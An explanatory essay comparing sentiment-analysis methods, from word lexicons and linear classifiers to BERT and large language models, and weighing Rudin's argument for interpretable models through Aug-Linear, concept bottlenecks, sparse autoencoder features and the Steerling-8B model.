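Reagan and colleagues advise against using lexicons on texts as short as headlines, so the comparison tests lexicons where they are weakest. Rathje and colleagues add that researchers may still prefer lexicons because GPT is a black box. Lexicons are also more stable. The same edition of labMT always gives a text the same score, but sentiment ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 correlated at 0.79, so repeating a study with a newer version of GPT may give different results.

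All three GPT models are now far out of date. *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) tested newer ones on sentences from Nepali politicians' and journalists' tweets. It included no lexicon, but it trained linear classifiers on single words, pairs of words and short sequences of characters. It compared the best of these with NepBERTa, a BERT model for Nepali, and with commercial language models given only instructions. One test used three categories and another used five, from strongly negative to strongly positive.

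| Method | Macro-F1, three categories | Macro-F1, five categories | Positive and negative confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.766 | 0.633 | 5.2% |
| NepBERTa | 0.877 | 0.721 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.891 | 0.786 | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.896 | 0.838 | 0.4% |

With three categories, the linear classifier labelled 79% of the sentences correctly, and NepBERTa and Claude each labelled 89% correctly. Choosing the transparent method would therefore mean about ten more errors per hundred sentences. The difference may not be the same on ordinary tweets, because Baral and colleagues kept only sentences on which two annotators agreed.

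Part of the gap comes from NepBERTa's earlier training on about 800 million words of Nepali news. The linear classifier learned only from 2,235 labelled sentences. With 224 labelled sentences, NepBERTa reached 0.833, higher than the linear classifier reached with all 2,235.

Another part comes from the way words combine. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) breaks down the accuracy of three methods on 1,200 financial news articles by kind of language. FinBERT is a BERT model for financial text, and LLaMA-3 is a language model Meta released in 2024.

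| Kind of language | Lexicon | FinBERT | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative | 64.1% | 75.6% | 81.2% |
| Numbers in context | 51.9% | 70.1% | 77.4% |
| Statements about the future | 49.1% | 71.2% | 82.6% |
| Ambiguous events | 47.2% | 66.7% | 75.9% |
| Negation | 46.2% | 68.1% | 78.1% |
| Contrasting clauses | 43.8% | 69.4% | 80.3% |

The lexicon trailed LLaMA-3 by 17 percentage points on plain language and by 37 points on contrasts. One would expect this pattern from a method in which one word can't change another's effect. The overall gap is probably smaller in everyday news, because the researchers deliberately sampled many articles on which the methods disagreed.

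More accurate classifiers can still make systematic errors. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) cites evidence that a text's length and formality also affect transformers' sentiment scores.

### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read instead of black boxes with explanations attached. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. An imperfect imitation gives a false account of some cases, one in ten if it is right 90% of the time, and a user cannot tell which ones. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary.

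A surrogate model can also reproduce a black box's outputs for the wrong reasons. Suppose a black box predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate that uses race could match most of the predictions, and its explanation for a prediction would be that the defendant is black. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica may have made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use.

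Rudin also describes practical problems with COMPAS. It ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, most forms contain at least one error. A set of three rules based on age and the number of past crimes is about as accurate as COMPAS.

This last result supports the argument's premise that a readable model need not be less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and makes this claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the researchers correct the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

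Word counts are structured data too, but they often lack the meaning Rudin's premise requires. An arrest means the same thing whatever else is in the record, while "great" can be praise or part of a complaint. In the Nepali and financial tests, adding up words was clearly less accurate. However, logistic regression came within 2 percentage points of BERT at detecting fake hotel reviews, and linear classifiers also did well on Amazon reviews. The premise therefore holds for some text tasks but not others, and one has to train both kinds of model to find out which.

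Researchers can also improve a black-box classifier by checking its input, without understanding the network's calculation. Baral and colleagues looked at the tokens that NepBERTa received and found that its default settings deleted nearly 45% of the vowel signs and similar marks in the text. Correcting this raised its macro-F1 from 0.793 to 0.877.

Rudin's objection to imitations also doesn't apply to every explanation. "Deleting 'leaks' lowers this probability by 0.15" is a true statement about a black box, even though it leaves out most of the calculation. But a defendant or loan applicant may need the whole calculation to contest it. When a task requires both the whole calculation and an understanding of context, one option is to give the readable model better features than single words.

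### Phrase weights from a language model

Aug-Linear, which Chandan Singh and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the words of a linear classifier with short phrases and uses a language model to help set their weights. It works as follows:

1. The program cuts the text into phrases, for example all single words and pairs of neighbouring words.
2. The language model converts each phrase, separately from the rest of the text, into an embedding.
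3. The program adds up the embeddings and fits a linear classifier to the total.

Because the last step is linear, each phrase has a fixed weight:

score = *b* + *w* · (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) = *b* + *w* · *e*₁ + *w* · *e*₂ + … + *w* · *e*ₙ

Here *e* is a phrase's embedding, *w* is the list of learned weights, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, *w* were (0.5, 2.0) and the embedding of "not good" were (0.2, −0.9). The phrase's weight would be 0.1 − 1.8 = −1.7. If "not great" never occurred in training, an ordinary linear classifier would have no weight for it. With embeddings, if "not great" had the similar embedding (0.3, −0.8), its weight would be 0.15 − 1.6 = −1.45.

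This gives the linear classifier some of the prior knowledge that helped NepBERTa. It can also score "not good" and "not bad" correctly, like any classifier with weights for pairs of words. Once the program stores the weights, it no longer needs the language model for those phrases, and anyone can check the sum.

But the phrases have to be long enough. With pairs of words, "not a good kettle" becomes "not a", "a good" and "good kettle", none of which contains both "not" and "good". The table of weights also doesn't explain why the language model placed "not great" near "not good".

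### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck lets the network read the whole text before anything is added up. The network first estimates how strongly each named concept is present, and a second step calculates the output from these estimates alone. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the second step in the original design is a weighted sum. Training needs labels for both the concepts and the final categories, and it penalises errors in predicting either.

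Take the kettle review again: "This kettle is not great. The lid broke." Suppose a network rates three concepts from 0 to 1, and the classifier has a constant of 1.00.

| Concept | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a broken part | 0.95 | −2.0 | −1.90 |
| Praises the product | 0.10 | +3.0 | +0.30 |
| Expresses disappointment | 0.70 | −1.5 | −1.05 |

The log-odds of a positive review are 1.00 − 1.90 + 0.30 − 1.05 = −1.65, so the probability is 0.16. The contributions add up exactly to the log-odds, and "not" and "great" don't need separate numbers because the network has already combined them in its rating for praise.

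Suppose the network overlooks "not" and rates the praise at 0.80. The contribution of praise rises to +2.40, the log-odds to +0.45 and the probability to 0.61. The classifier then labels the complaint positive, and its explanation still adds up. Someone who compares the three lines with the review will see that the rating for praise is wrong. Unlike in an ordinary transformer, they can correct the rating directly, and changing it back to 0.10 restores the correct label.

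The network is still a black box, though it now produces three numbers instead of one, and the list doesn't show why it rated the praise at 0.80. Finding out which words were responsible would require applying LIME, SHAP or gradients to that rating, with all the choices those methods involve.

The names may also be wrong. If most training reviews that mention a broken part also mention a return, the network may respond to the word "returned" instead. It would then detect a broken part in "I returned it because I ordered the wrong colour." The contributions would still add up, but testing the network on such reviews would reveal the error. The weights can also be ambiguous, as in any trained linear model, because broken parts and disappointment tend to occur together.

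A bottleneck also loses whatever its concepts leave out. The three-concept classifier could not use a complaint about the price, for instance. Later designs add an unnamed channel for the remaining information, and training discourages this channel from duplicating the named concepts. The channel helps accuracy, but its part of the score has no readable explanation.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

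Making a concept bottleneck requires someone to choose the concepts and label examples of them. A sparse autoencoder looks for features inside a language model that already exists. It is a small neural network that takes the list of numbers the language model has computed for a token and rewrites it as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

list ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*d*ₖ

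Each *d* is a fixed list of numbers that stands for one feature, and *a* is the feature's strength, which is usually zero. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the original list accurately with few active features. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. A linear classifier can use the strengths in place of word counts, so its log-odds divide exactly among the features.

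Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, built such a classifier for single sentences from film reviews. Their autoencoder had 32,768 features and took its input from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. About 1,400 features had nonzero weights, and the classifier was 76.1% accurate. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model reached 91% and a Gemini model 85% on sentences from the same collection, with only a basic instruction. The comparison is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general, because GPT-2 is a small and very old model.

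Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether the features that influenced the classifier influenced GPT-2. They strengthened 116 features one at a time and recorded the change in how likely GPT-2 was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word. The size of a feature's average contribution to the classifier had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the size of this change, and the direction of the contribution was unrelated to the direction of the change (−0.05). The classifier's weights predicted the direction better (0.41), but not the size.

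This doesn't make the classifier's sum wrong, because the classifier and GPT-2's later layers use the same features in different calculations. The contributions describe only the classifier's calculation, not how GPT-2 itself evaluates a sentence.

In another test, the researchers edited sentences and checked whether the contributions identified the features whose strength had changed. A changed feature ranked above an unchanged one 79% of the time after they added a clause with a clear sentiment, but only 52% of the time, about chance, after they deleted the only sentiment word. A list of active features may therefore be a poor guide to what is missing from a text.

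The names of the features are also uncertain. Xie and Al-Moubayed point out that reading the texts in which a feature is strongest shows where it occurs, but not what causes it or what effect it has. A feature that is strongest in "The lid broke" and "The handle snapped" might respond to damage, to kitchenware or to short sentences, and finding out which requires varying the texts.

### Steerling-8B

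The company Guide Labs has built a concept bottleneck into a whole language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and a layer of concepts between the transformer and the step that scores each possible output token. The company extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained a separate model to mark these concepts in over a trillion tokens of text.

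A language model normally scores a possible output token *y* by multiplying its final list of numbers *h* by a list *W* for that token. In Steerling-8B, *h* is itself a sum. In outline, if *a* is a concept's strength, *d* its list of numbers and *r* the part that no concept accounts for, then

score of *y* = *a*₁(*d*₁ · *W*) + *a*₂(*d*₂ · *W*) + … + *r* · *W*

Each product is one concept's contribution to the token's score, and the products and the remainder add up exactly to that score. If a user asked for a verdict on the kettle review, the score of the word "negative" would split up this way. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model and see how the output changes.

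Guide Labs, the source of all the performance figures, reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so some of the shortfall may come from Steerling-8B's lighter training rather than its concept layer. To separate the two effects, the company trained smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computation. The concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

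These results are good evidence that an exact sum over concepts need not severely hurt a language model's performance. They extend Rudin's argument to a field where the features aren't given in advance. But the comparison is with other models of about 8 billion parameters, not with the strongest models of 2026, and general benchmarks don't measure how well Steerling-8B classifies reviews.

Its explanations are also too long to meet Rudin's standard. Rudin cites the finding that people can keep about seven items in mind at once, and nobody can read 33,000 contributions, so users see a selection, as they do with a word shift graph. The concept layer holds only 4% of the parameters. Most of the rest are in the transformer that computes how strongly each concept is present, and that computation is as hard to follow as in any other language model.

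The exact sum doesn't show which words of the review led to the verdict. Steerling-8B has a separate attribution method for that. The method uses the model's mask token as its baseline and still needs a rule for dividing the credit between "not" and "great".
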